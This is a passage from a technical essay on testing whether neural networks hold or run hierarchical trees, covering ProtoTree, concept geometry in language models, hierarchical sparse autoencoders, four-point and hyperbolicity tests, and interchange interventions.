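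On photographs of 200 bird species, a single tree reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.8 to 87.5% for less interpretable networks. On 196 types of car, it reached 86.6%, compared with about 94%. Averaging five trees raised these figures to 87.2% and 91.5%, but a reader then has five trees to follow. The bird tree had about 200 prototypes, with an average of 8.3 and a maximum of 9 on any path.

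Hard routing agreed with soft routing on 98.7% of the bird images. With hard routing, a prototype off the path has no effect on the answer, so the computation claim is true of this part of the model by construction. This doesn't show that the claim is true of the convolutional network, which processes the whole image before the first test.

People may still not understand what a node tests. Nauta and colleagues found that some prototypes show background, such as a green leaf that separates gray catbirds from black terns, which usually appear against sky or water. Seeing the prototype at least lets a reader discover this bias. Prototypes near the root were sometimes less clear than those near the tree's leaves, probably because one image part has to divide many species into two groups. In a study with 15 people, *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification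 Models* (2022) found only 20% of ProtoTree's prototypes fully useful for identifying a class.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) evaluated ProtoTree on a larger scale, with 50 participants per task. The full bird tree, with 511 nodes before pruning, overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions on a path, which led to one of four species. At each decision, they judged whether a prototype was present. On images that the model had classified correctly, they reached the right species 33.8% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

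Participants' ratings of how similar the prototypes were to the image had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's scores. In a separate task, participants believed 66.0% of the model's correct predictions and 62.8% of its wrong ones. They answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain these results.

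## Trees of concepts inside language models

The final layer of a language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the token's weight vector with the representation of the text so far. An image classifier's final layer scores classes in the same way, and Wan and colleagues clustered the class weight vectors to get a tree of classes. In a language model, we can also ask whether a broad concept such as "animal" has its own vector, and how the vectors for "bird" and "fish" relate to it.

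### A right angle at each level

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) start by requiring that adding the "animal" vector to the representation make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "canary" versus "salmon". Otherwise, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and "bird". All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with the vector, and all other words must also share a single inner product with it.

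Now take the difference between the bird vector and the animal vector, which separates birds from other animals. If the animal vector had any component along this difference, adding it would favor birds over fish, which the condition forbids. So

ℓ(animal) · (ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

The bird vector is therefore the animal vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it. For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "fish" (2, −1). The refinements are then (0, 1) and (0, −1), both perpendicular to (2, 0). Bird and fish still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because they share the animal part.

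Angles depend on how we scale the space, so Park and colleagues apply a whitening transformation, which shifts and stretches the space until the token vectors vary equally in every direction. A matching change to the text representations keeps the model's predictions the same.

"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tests its theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet. It estimates a vector for each concept from 70% of the concept's words and checks the vector on the rest. The held-out words had roughly the expected inner product with the vector, while random words had an inner product close to zero. As predicted, the cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was also close to zero.

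They then added vectors that lead from one broad concept to another and calculated how the log odds between pairs of words changed (mean ± standard deviation):

| Added vector | Change between the broad concepts | Change between two narrower concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | −0.06 ± 1.22 (mammal to reptile) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | 0.38 ± 1.54 (crystal to food) |
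| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | −0.15 ± 1.14 (athlete to player) |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word against a plant word by about 170. On average, the vector hardly changes the odds of a mammal word against a reptile word, but the standard deviation of 1.22 means it changes the odds for a typical pair by a factor of about three, up or down.

### Would any vectors pass?

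*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, argues that these right angles are trivial. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is only 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Whitening pushes the token vectors even closer to right angles. The post found the same pattern for categories of unrelated objects and for token vectors from an untrained model.

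But random directions don't satisfy the condition. If the vectors for "bird" and "animal" were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, subtracting "animal" from "bird" would give a refinement that points partly away from "animal", with a cosine of −0.71. Park and colleagues found that the cosine was far from zero when they replaced each parent with a random concept.

What does satisfy the condition automatically is the overlap between the word lists. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we invent a category for the tokens a, b and c and a subcategory for a alone. If a category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the refinement is a − (a + b + c)/3, which is perpendicular to (a + b + c)/3 whatever the tokens mean. (The post adds the three vectors instead of averaging them, which gives an inner product of −2 and not the zero it reports, but the argument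 works with averages.)

Replying to such criticism on LessWrong, Park accepted that the original experiments needed more baselines. For one new baseline, the team shuffled the token vectors among the words, so that "mammal" and "animal" became nested lists of unrelated vectors. The right angles remained, which confirms that nesting is enough to produce them. The team then estimated each concept's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the narrower concept's sample was no longer nested inside the broader one's. This time the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but not for the real ones.

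The effect is about as large as expected. If token vectors were perpendicular and simply averaged, a child with a third of its parent's words should have a cosine of about −0.19 under this sampling, and Park and colleagues mention values around −0.2. The real vectors stay near zero, presumably because animal words resemble one another, so leaving some out barely changes the average. Shuffling also removed the similarity between siblings such as mammals and birds. The criticism was therefore right about the original test, but the trained vectors carry information about the taxonomy.

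### Word statistics are enough

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain this geometry without assuming that language models have special machinery for hierarchies. Words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text, and this tendency by itself produces both a hierarchy and the approximate right angles.

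The arithmetic is the same as for the shared properties of the canary, salmon, oak and rose. Nava and Wyart fit the curve 1.967·e^(−1.235d) to the co-occurrence of words at distance d in the tree. For the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", this gives 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.166 for siblings and 0.014 for words on different branches. The common mode has a strength of 1.967 + 0.166 + 0.014 + 0.014 = 2.161, the animal–plant mode 1.967 + 0.166 − 0.014 − 0.014 = 2.105, and the bird–fish mode 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. The broad distinction is again stronger than the fine one. Nava and Wyart prove this ordering for complete binary trees whenever co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

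Nava and Wyart checked the predicted directions on thousands of small trees sampled from WordNet. The predictions matched the directions in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, much better than a version with shuffled labels did. The predictions also matched Gemma's token vectors. When Nava and Wyart ran Park and colleagues' test on vectors built from the fitted curve alone, the refinements were again nearly perpendicular to the parents.

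The representation claim still holds, since Gemma's vectors are arranged in a tree. But a table of word counts has the same arrangement and doesn't run any tests, so the arrangement alone doesn't show that Gemma runs them.

Park and colleagues' method works only on the final layer because it takes its scaling from the token vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to intermediate layers and to names with several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" within "baseball player". According to Nava and Wyart's summary, a linear transformation of a model's hidden activations can predict a broader concept's representation from that of a narrower one.

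### Sparse autoencoders

All of these methods need a list of concepts that people have written down. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its own list of features from a network's activations. It is a small separate network that tries to rebuild each activation vector x from a few features:

f = σ(E(x − b)),

x̂ = Df + b.

The encoder E gives every feature a score, and σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of the decoder D is one feature's direction. To compute x̂, the SAE adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength in f, and adds a constant vector b. Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping few features active.

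There are two common ways to keep f sparse. In one, σ is ReLU, and the loss includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the strengths. In the other, σ keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. An SAE usually has far more features than x has dimensions. An SAE for the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small might have 24,576 features, with 32 to 80 active on a typical token.

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with ReLU, each feature is in effect an oblique split on the activations. The SAE makes all these splits at once, and its equations don't arrange the features in a hierarchy. Researchers began to see hierarchies when they compared SAEs of different sizes.

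### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE may have several narrow features where a smaller one trained on the same activations has a single broad feature. This is called feature splitting. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some cases that belong to the broad concept, and a narrow feature activates on them instead.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured splitting and absorption in SAEs trained on Gemma, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, using the task of detecting a token's first letter. To measure splitting, the researchers trained a probe that could use only the k best SAE features, then raised k by one and looked for a jump in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms. A second feature helped considerably for the letter L, so the SAE had split "starts with L", but it made little difference for N. To measure absorption, they counted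 tokens that start with a given letter but did not activate the main features for that letter. Larger and sparser SAEs had more absorption.

It is tempting to see splitting as the SAE revealing the next level of a tree in the model. But the sparsity pressure can cause both effects without any change in the model. Suppose every animal has a component of length 1 in the "animal" direction and another of length 1, perpendicular to the first, for its kind. The following dictionaries all rebuild a canary and a salmon exactly:

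| Features in the SAE | Active for a canary | Active for a salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, canary detail, salmon detail | 2 | 2 |
| Animal (off for canaries), whole canary, salmon detail | 1 | 2 |
| Whole canary, whole salmon | 1 | 1 |

The top row matches the hierarchy, but it has the most active features. The middle row shows absorption, and the bottom row shows splitting. A penalty on feature strengths also favors fewer active features. With decoder directions of length 1, coding the canary as "animal" plus a detail gives a total strength of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single feature for the whole canary has a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

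If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has room for only one feature to cover two animals, the best feature is the average of their representations, which is a broad animal feature. With room for more features, the broad feature splits, but the model's activations don't change.

Features can split even when the concepts have no hierarchy. Suppose the inputs are red and blue triangles and squares, with color and shape independent. An SAE with four features can give each combination its own feature, so that each input activates one feature instead of two, one for color and one for shape. A smaller SAE might have a single "red" feature. Someone comparing the two SAEs would see "red" split into "red triangle" and "red square" and might conclude that shape is a subdivision of color. But the smaller SAE could equally have had a "triangle" feature, which would appear to split by color.

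Sparsity can also push towards a shared parent, depending on how many of its children occur together. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, gives a formula for the point where this happens. Suppose k kinds of fruit are active at once, and each adds a perpendicular detail of length α to what they share. If the cost is the squared error plus λ for each active feature, coding everything with one "fruit" feature costs kα² + λ, and using one feature for each kind costs kλ. The single parent is cheaper when

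λ > α²k / (k − 1).

With α = 0.5 and three kinds, the threshold is 0.375. When only one kind is active, as when an animal is either a canary or a salmon, no penalty is high enough to make the parent the better choice. Zhang uses "absorption" for children collapsing into a parent, roughly the opposite of its usual meaning. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model, the gaps between parent and child directions followed the predicted order on families of WordNet concepts that Zhang had held out. The partial correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

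The features an SAE finds therefore depend on its size, its sparsity and the mix of inputs, as well as on the model, so feature splitting is weak evidence that the model contains a tree.

### Designs that favor a hierarchy

Park and colleagues suggested that SAEs should represent "animal" and the difference between "bird" and "animal", instead of learning overlapping features for the two concepts. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, so several teams changed the loss, the encoder or the architecture.

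Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss in 2025 with the Matryoshka SAE, which divides the features into nested groups and requires each group to rebuild the input using only its own features. A small inner group has no room for every kind of animal, so training fills it with broad features. In the canary example above, if the broad "animal" feature stays off, the inner group rebuilds none of the canary and its squared error is 2 instead of 1. Absorption still uses one fewer active feature, but it now also increases the error.

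According to *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), Bussmann and colleagues found that the Matryoshka SAE learned both parent and child features without absorption on artificial data where the parents and children were known. However, its loss favors features that are useful when only a few features are available, and such features would tend to be broad whether or not they have any special role in the language model.

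Costa and colleagues (2025) changed the SAE's encoder instead. Their encoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the feature that best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Suppose a canary's activation is (2, 1), with 2 for "animal" and 1 for the kind of animal. The algorithm picks "animal" first, because 2 is larger than 1, and then picks the canary feature from the remaining (0, 1).

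The order looks like a path down a tree, but it depends on which features are available. If the SAE also has a feature for the whole canary, with direction (2, 1)/√5, that feature scores 2.24 and is picked first. It accounts for the entire input, so "animal" never activates. Matching pursuit is compatible with a hierarchy but doesn't prevent absorption. It did outperform the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with correlations within and between levels. Cao and colleagues report that the Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct those inputs.

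Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, changed the architecture to match Park and colleagues' geometry. Each broad feature gets a small SAE of its own, which runs only when the broad feature is active. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Pⱼx)),

where the sum runs over the k active broad features. Feature j has strength zⱼ and direction dⱼ. The matrix Pⱼ reduces the activation to a few dimensions, the small SAE selects a single sub-feature there, and Uⱼ maps the result back. A corgi then becomes "dog" plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The loss also includes the error of the broad features alone, with a weight of 0.1, so that they have to mean something and can't serve merely as switches.

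They trained the hierarchical SAE on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles in several languages. With 16 or 64 sub-features for each broad feature, it reconstructed the activations better than a standard top-k SAE. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the hierarchical version has many more features. It needed only a little more computation because most of the sub-SAEs are off at any time.

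In one example, a broad "marriage" feature has sub-features for divorce, engagement and marriage. The contexts that activate them include the opera *The Marriage of Figaro* and a highway near Bridal Falls, so the grouping seems to follow wording as well as meaning. Every broad feature gets the same number of sub-features, even if the concept has only two kinds or none. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a similar design but lets several sub-features of one parent be active together.

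### Tree SAE

In these designs, a feature has at most one level below it, or else researchers have to work out the parents and children after training. Cao and colleagues instead built a tree of several levels into the SAE itself. Each feature has one assigned parent, and a gating rule applies down the tree:

f*ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) if the parent's f* is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

Features at the top level have no gate. The loss resembles the Matryoshka loss in that it trains the top level to reconstruct the input by itself, the top two levels to reconstruct it together, and so on.

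The usual way to find parents in other SAEs is activation coverage, the share of a child's active inputs on which the parent is also active:

coverage(p, c) = Σₓ 1[f_p(x) > 0 and f_c(x) > 0] / Σₓ 1[f_c(x) > 0].

The expression in square brackets counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. If a "Monday" feature is active on 200 tokens and a "time" feature is active on 196 of them, the coverage is 0.98. The pair counts as parent and child if the coverage exceeds a chosen threshold.

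Cao and colleagues show that high coverage can be meaningless. One feature in a four-level Tree SAE was active on about 20% of all tokens and had no meaning they could identify. Its direction was close to the one along which the activations vary most. Yet it had perfect coverage of most features with a clear meaning, so it passed as their parent. They attribute this to how often the feature is active, but chance overlap would give a coverage of only about 20%. The gating rule may have contributed, because it guarantees perfect coverage of any children assigned to the feature.

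In another example, a two-level Tree SAE had a time feature that was active on words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Two of its children were more specific time features, but a third was active on "Republican" and "Democrat". Although the time feature was only weakly active on these party names, the coverage score was perfect because coverage counts any activation above zero.

Coverage can also miss a real parent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that in a top-k SAE, a feature with a positive score may still be off because k other features scored higher. A suitable parent could lose coverage for that reason alone.

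### The reconstruction condition

To exclude false parents, Cao and colleagues require the parent's direction to help represent the child's concept. They train a linear probe to tell tokens on which the child is active from all other tokens, and use the probe's weight vector, d*, as the concept's true direction. With d_c and d_p for the child's and parent's decoder directions, the reconstruction score is

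min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p).

Taking the minimum means both directions have to align with the concept. If the inner products were 0.6 for the child and 0.3 for the parent, the score would be 0.3. For the party names, the time feature's inner product is very low, so the pair fails. The dense feature fails with all ten children tested.

Alignment alone can also lead to the wrong parent. For the "Monday" feature, a feature for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe's direction slightly better than the time feature did. A parent should also be active throughout the child's range, so a pair has to meet both the alignment and coverage conditions.

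Even then, d* isn't an independent definition of the concept. The probe learns from the child feature's own activity, so if the child represents an odd mixture of things, d* will point towards that mixture.

### How well the designs did

Cao and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, each with 24,576 features and trained on 500 million tokens. They set the number of active features at four levels from 32 to 80, though matching pursuit could use fewer when fewer were enough.

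The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs did about equally well on splitting and absorption, and both did better than the top-k SAE. The matching pursuit SAE did worst on both measures, but it reconstructed the activations best, followed by the Tree SAE. The matching pursuit SAE's features were also the hardest to interpret, as measured by how well a language model could predict when a feature would be active.

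For their main comparison of parent–child pairs, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each SAE's features and looked up their children. A pair passed the reconstruction test if both of its directions were among the five, out of 24,576, that best matched the child's probe. Pairs from Tree SAEs passed considerably more often than pairs from any other design, though some still failed. The built-in tree was also slightly better at identifying children than a search based on coverage. This is useful progress, but the Tree SAE had an advantage because its loss encourages both of the conditions used in the test.

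Other measurements also support describing the features as a tree. Siblings were active together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases of the parent. Parent and child directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.044, but this is weaker evidence because random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03, and pairs with perfect coverage in the top-k SAE averaged 0.060.

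The process that assigns children to parents is another reason for caution. Features that never activate are a common problem in SAEs, and the gating rule makes it worse because a child with an inactive parent can't learn. During training, the program moves inactive children to parents whose inputs have the largest accumulated error. If two parents have accumulated errors of 12 and 6, and there are three children to place, the first gets two and the second gets one. In a four-level SAE, this reassignment reduced the share of inactive features on the third level from 8% to almost zero.

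This is a sensible way to use the SAE's capacity. But it puts a feature under a parent because reconstruction under that parent needs improvement, and the feature then learns something useful there. The shape of the finished tree therefore reflects how features were allocated as well as how the concepts are structured. Halfway through training, the program also moves any features that are still inactive to the top of the tree, where no parent gates them.

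A tree may also be too restrictive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues treat each feature as the set of inputs that activate it, so feature A sits below feature B when A's set lies inside B's. This usually produces a lattice, in which a feature can have several parents. For example, "canary" could sit below both "animal" and "yellow thing", but a Tree SAE allows it only one parent. They warn that such a hierarchy comes from the geometry of the activations and need not match human categories.

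### Does the model test the parent first?

An SAE takes its activations from a single layer, such as layer 5 of GPT-2 small or layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, where the information for the parent and the child is present in the same vector. Coverage measures whether two features occur together, and the reconstruction score measures whether their directions are related. Neither shows which feature the model computed first, or whether computing one required the other.

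A Tree SAE or a hierarchical SAE applies its gates in order, but those gates are part of the SAE, not the language model. If the "dog" feature is off, the SAE leaves out "corgi", while the language model still processes the original activations. Matching pursuit also makes its sequence of choices entirely in the encoder. We can't infer such an order in a network from its features, because Brill and Carlson's network, trained on percolation data, represented a planted taxonomy without any sign of working down it layer by layer.

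At the final layer, adding a vector v to the representation changes the log odds between two tokens by the inner product of v with the difference between their token vectors. This change is the same for any text, so adding the refinement from fish to bird multiplies the odds of "canary" against "salmon" by the same factor whether the passage is about animals or roses. The linear four-item network behaved the same way when we moved the rose towards "bird". The final layer has the geometry of a taxonomy, but the difference between birds and fish has the same effect there whether or not "animal" is present. Any such condition would have to be applied in an earlier layer, where ReLU-like units and attention can make the effect of one feature depend on another.

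## How to test whether a tree is the network's own

Hierarchical clustering, the merging procedure used to build an NBDT, returns a tree for any set of points, even points with no hierarchy. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) notes that one can draw such a tree for any network, and *A Data Mining Approach for Detecting Collusion in Unproctored Online Exams* (2023) warns that clustering imposes a hierarchy that may not exist. So a tree built from a network's representations is little evidence that they are hierarchical unless it passes a test that data without a hierarchy would fail.

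### Four points and three sums

Distances in a tree satisfy the four-point condition, which other distances usually violate. Any four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each split. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (Chakerian and Holmes, 2010) credits this condition to Buneman and explains that distances satisfying it can always be represented by a tree. Half the difference between the two largest sums measures how far the distances depart from a tree.

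Suppose the canary and the salmon are 2 apart, the oak and the rose are 2 apart, and every animal is 6 from every plant. Pairing animal with animal and plant with plant gives 2 + 2 = 4. The other two pairings match animals with plants and each give 6 + 6 = 12, so the departure is 0. The sums also show that the branch between the two groups has length (12 − 4)/2 = 4, because the paths in a mixed pairing cross it twice and those in the first pairing never do.

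Suppose the four items are now a red triangle, a blue triangle, a red square and a blue square, and the distance between two items is the number of features on which they differ. They form a square with sides of 1 and opposite corners 2 apart. The sums are 2, 2 and 4, so the departure is 1. Clustering would still return a tree, with either color or shape at the root depending on how the program breaks the tie.

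The male and female canaries and salmon from the discussion of learning order are a harder case. Each species has three properties of its own and each sex has one, so two animals differ in 2 properties if only their sex differs, 6 if only their species differs, and 8 if both do.

| Items | Three sums | Departure |
|---|---|---|
| Canary, salmon, oak, rose | 4, 12, 12 | 0 |
| Red and blue triangles and squares | 2, 2, 4 | 1 |
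| Male and female canaries and salmon | 4, 12, 16 | 2 |

Clustering the last data set produces no ties and puts species at the root. The resulting tree looks as convincing as the real taxonomy, but checking the four-point condition distinguishes the two.

Four items that are all equally far apart also pass, because their three sums are the same. Their tree is a star, in which four branches meet at one point and form no groups. Image classifiers approach an equal-angle arrangement with this shape late in training. A departure near zero therefore supports a hierarchy only if the inner branches are clearly longer than zero.

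### Squared or ordinary distance

The condition requires distances that add up along a path. Suppose each branch of a taxonomy moves the representation by a step perpendicular to all the other steps. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two items is the sum of the squared steps on the path between them. Squared Euclidean distances are therefore exact tree distances, while unsquared distances may not be.

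For example, let the steps from the root to "animal" and "plant" have length 1, the further steps to the canary and the oak also have length 1, and the steps to the salmon and the rose have length 3. The squared distances give sums of 20, 24 and 24, a departure of 0. The ordinary distances give 6.32, 6.47 and 6.93, a departure of 0.23, although the items form a perfect tree. (If every item were equally far from the root, both versions would pass.)

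For evenly spaced points on a straight line, the steps all point the same way. Ordinary distances then give sums of 2, 4 and 4 and pass, while squared distances give 2, 8 and 10 and fail. Choosing a distance therefore means assuming something about how the network represents the branches, and it is best to choose before seeing which distance scores better.

### Hyperbolicity

For larger sets, researchers often report Gromov hyperbolicity, δ, the largest departure among all sets of four points. Because δ grows with the scale of the data, they divide either δ or 2δ by the largest distance between any two points. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses 2δ. With that version, a perfect tree scores 0 and a square scores 0.59, the highest possible score for ordinary Euclidean distances.

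Chakerian and Holmes ran simulations on an equivalent scale to see what scores to expect. Points from a simulated evolutionary tree scored 0.07 to 0.08, since random mutations blur the distances slightly. Random points in 25 dimensions scored 0.41 to 0.45. *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports an average of about 0.3 for text embeddings (vectors that represent pieces of text) and describes them as tree-like. If it uses the same scale, the embeddings are more tree-like than the random points but much less so than the simulated tree.

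Comparisons like this need random points with the same number of dimensions as the network's layer. In 2,000 dimensions, the distances between normally distributed random points typically vary by about 1.6%, so the three sums are almost equal and the score is low, even though the tree is close to a star. A single outlier can also lower the score by increasing the largest distance. For the corners of a square with sides of 1, adding one point 100 units away reduces the score from 0.59 to about 0.01.

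On the other hand, a few bad sets of four can hide a structure that is mostly a tree. *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* (2012) shows that adding some random links between the leaves of a tree-like graph can raise δ to about the graph's diameter. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) explains that some researchers prefer the average departure for this reason. The two measures can differ a lot. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) measured distances between whole language models and found an average departure of 0.015 of the largest distance, but a maximum of 0.12 to 0.16. The paper treats that result as descriptive only, because one of its two distance measures averages squared distances.

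In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the four-point test to the tokens of each prompt in ten language models. They report that final layers are more tree-like than middle ones. But their formula, δ divided by the largest distance, can't exceed 0.29 for Euclidean distances, and their reported medians are higher. Their ranking of the layers is weak evidence until someone explains this discrepancy.

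### Cophenetic correlation

The cophenetic correlation measures how well a clustering tree preserves the distances it was built from. The cophenetic distance between two items is the height at which the tree first joins them. The measure is the correlation between these heights and the original distances over all pairs of items, and it equals 1 for a perfect fit.

With average linkage, which merges groups by the average distance between their members, the cophenetic correlation is 1 for the canary, salmon, oak and rose and 0.5 for the colored shapes. It is 0.94 for the male and female canaries and salmon, although sex isn't nested inside species. The tree joins the two species at a height of 7, which is close to the real distances of 6 and 8. So a high cophenetic correlation shows that the tree summarizes the distances well, but it doesn't rule out features that cut across the tree.

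The same correlation can compare a network's tree with an independent one. In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) built trees of 38 Indo-European languages from 12 language models. For each model, they estimated the distribution of its representations of 7,500 sentences in each language, measured how much these distributions differed between languages, and clustered the languages by those differences. They took the independent tree from a statistical study of related words for 170 concepts.

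The models' trees largely matched the reference tree. Versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on about 100 languages matched it better than versions trained mainly on English, which suggests that the match depends on what the models learned. The trees also had some clear mistakes. Greek and Welsh were grouped together in three models, and Slavic languages written in Cyrillic were separated from those written in the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Urdu, however, were in the same group despite their different scripts.

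Among eight of the models, those with a higher cophenetic correlation tended to do better on a multilingual reasoning test (a rank correlation of 0.81). For a stricter measure, which counts exactly matching groups, the correlation was only 0.38 and could easily be due to chance. The broad groups therefore seem to matter more than the exact neighbors. But more multilingual training could improve both the tree and the test scores, so the result doesn't show that the models use the tree to reason.

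### Controls

An untrained network with the same design is usually the first control to run. Its random layers often roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so if photographs of animals and plants already form two groups as inputs, the network's representations of them may too. The trained network's tree is evidence of learning only to the extent that it differs from the untrained network's. Yang and colleagues included this control, but with only one architecture, one set of random weights and two kinds of prompt.

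Shuffling the labels tests whether a match could be due to chance. *Emergence of Symbols in Neural Networks for Semantic Understanding and Communication* (2023) compared a tree of a network's learned symbols with distances between the names of the same classes. It then shuffled the symbols' elements and recalculated the cophenetic correlation 1,000 times. If the real value is higher than all 1,000 shuffled values, a match this good would arise by chance less than about once in 1,000 tries.

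A shuffle has to preserve everything besides the hierarchy that could produce the result. Park and colleagues did this by shuffling the token vectors while keeping the word lists nested. If they had shuffled the lists as well, they could have mistaken an effect of the nesting for a discovery about the model.

Running the extraction method on one network with several random seeds shows how much of the tree depends on the method's random choices, and running it on networks trained from different starting weights shows how much depends on the training run. If the trees from five equally accurate networks have five different roots, each root may still be real, but it is specific to its network and doesn't show how such networks generally solve the task.

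Held-out data help detect a tree that fits only the sample used to build it. Chakerian and Holmes describe a related check, the bootstrap, which rebuilds the tree many times from data redrawn with replacement. In one of their examples, 250 resampled data sets produced 72 different branching orders. Most of these trees were fairly close to one another, so the broad shape was more reliable than the exact order of the small branches. For a network, one can resample the inputs or the units and report how often each group reappears.

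### A rival without a tree

A tree also has to do better than a simpler description with no hierarchy, such as a list of independent features. We can compare the two by hiding some distances and seeing which one predicts them better.

Suppose we hide the distance of 8 between the male canary and the female salmon. If the animals formed a tree with species at the root, the two largest sums would be equal. The hidden distance plus 8 would then equal 12, so the tree predicts 4. A model with independent features for species and sex adds 6 and 2 and correctly predicts 8. If we instead hide the distance between the canary and the rose in the taxonomy of animals and plants, the tree correctly predicts 6, while independent features incorrectly predict 6 + 2 = 8.

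The test data can also favor the tree. WordNet allows a word to have several parents, but Nava and Wyart kept only the parent that made the hierarchy deepest. They also left out words with several meanings among the candidates. These choices are sensible for studying a tree, but the results can't show whether a structure with several parents would describe the vectors better. Cao and colleagues found, with their time feature and the names of political parties, that features inside a network can be active together without one being the parent of another.

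Word co-occurrences reproduce the hierarchy in Gemma's concept geometry without running any tests. Measuring distances between concepts therefore can't establish that the network itself runs the tree's tests, and showing that requires interventions.

### What the computation claim predicts

If a network really uses the four-item tree, it has a result for movement, a result for flight that matters only for animals, and a result for petals that matters only for plants. Changing the movement result should send the input to the other branch's test, while changing an animal's petals result should have no effect.

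An interchange intervention tests this by copying part of one run of the network into another. We run the network on a donor input, such as a rose, and save the activations that supposedly hold one test result. We then run it on a base input, such as a canary, replace the same part of its activations with the saved values, and let the network finish. The tree gives the answer that we should expect:

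| Base | Donor | Copied result | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon | Canary | Flight | Canary |
| Canary | Rose | Movement | Oak |
| Rose | Canary | Movement | Salmon |
| Canary | Rose | Petals | Canary |
| Rose | Canary | Flight | Rose |
| Canary | Rose | Movement and petals | Rose |

The second row is especially informative because the answer, "oak", is neither the base (canary) nor the donor (rose). A canary that "can't move" goes to the petals test, fails it, and is labeled an oak. If the copied activations contained everything about the rose, the answer would be "rose". Copying the petals result alone leaves the answer as "canary", but copying it along with the movement result changes the answer from "oak" to "rose".

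Geiger and colleagues developed this kind of test as part of a theory called causal abstraction. Roughly, a tree is a causal abstraction of a network if every swap in the network has the same effect as the corresponding swap in the tree. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory and its usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps for which the network and the tree give the same answer.

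This score can be high even when the copied activations have no effect on the network's answer. There are 16 ways to choose a base and a donor from the four items, including pairing an item with itself, and copying the flight result should change the answer in only 4 of them. Copying activations that have no effect would therefore score 75%. Researchers should report the swaps that ought to change the answer separately from those that ought to leave it alone. Both kinds are necessary, and the swaps have to cover each branch. Hada and colleagues changed VGG16's activations in the same way for every image, so they didn't test whether a split's effect depends on the branch.

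### Answers, scores and timing

Final answers alone can hide what the network does with an unused test. Code the results for movement, flight and petals as m, f and p, each 1 for yes and −1 for no. Suppose the last layer computes these scores and picks the highest:

canary: 10m + f, salmon: 10m − f,

rose: −10m + p, oak: −10m − p.

This layer passes every row of the table, although it only adds up the three results. Changing p from −1 to 1 moves the rose's score from 2 points below the oak's to 2 points above it, whether the input is a canary or a plant. For a canary, the canary score is too high for this change to affect the final answer. Comparing the final answers shows only that they depend on the three results as they do in the tree. To find out whether the network leaves the petals result unused for animals, we have to compare all the scores.

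Whether the network runs its tests in sequence is a separate question, which we can test by changing the movement result in an early layer. If the network selects its second test after the first, its later activations for flight or petals should change too. If it computes all three results at once and combines them at the end, only its answer should change. The network that Biau and colleagues build from a tree computes its results at once, although the computation claim is true of it. Probes like those that showed no progression through the layers in Brill and Carlson's network can suggest only where information appears.

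### Finding what to swap

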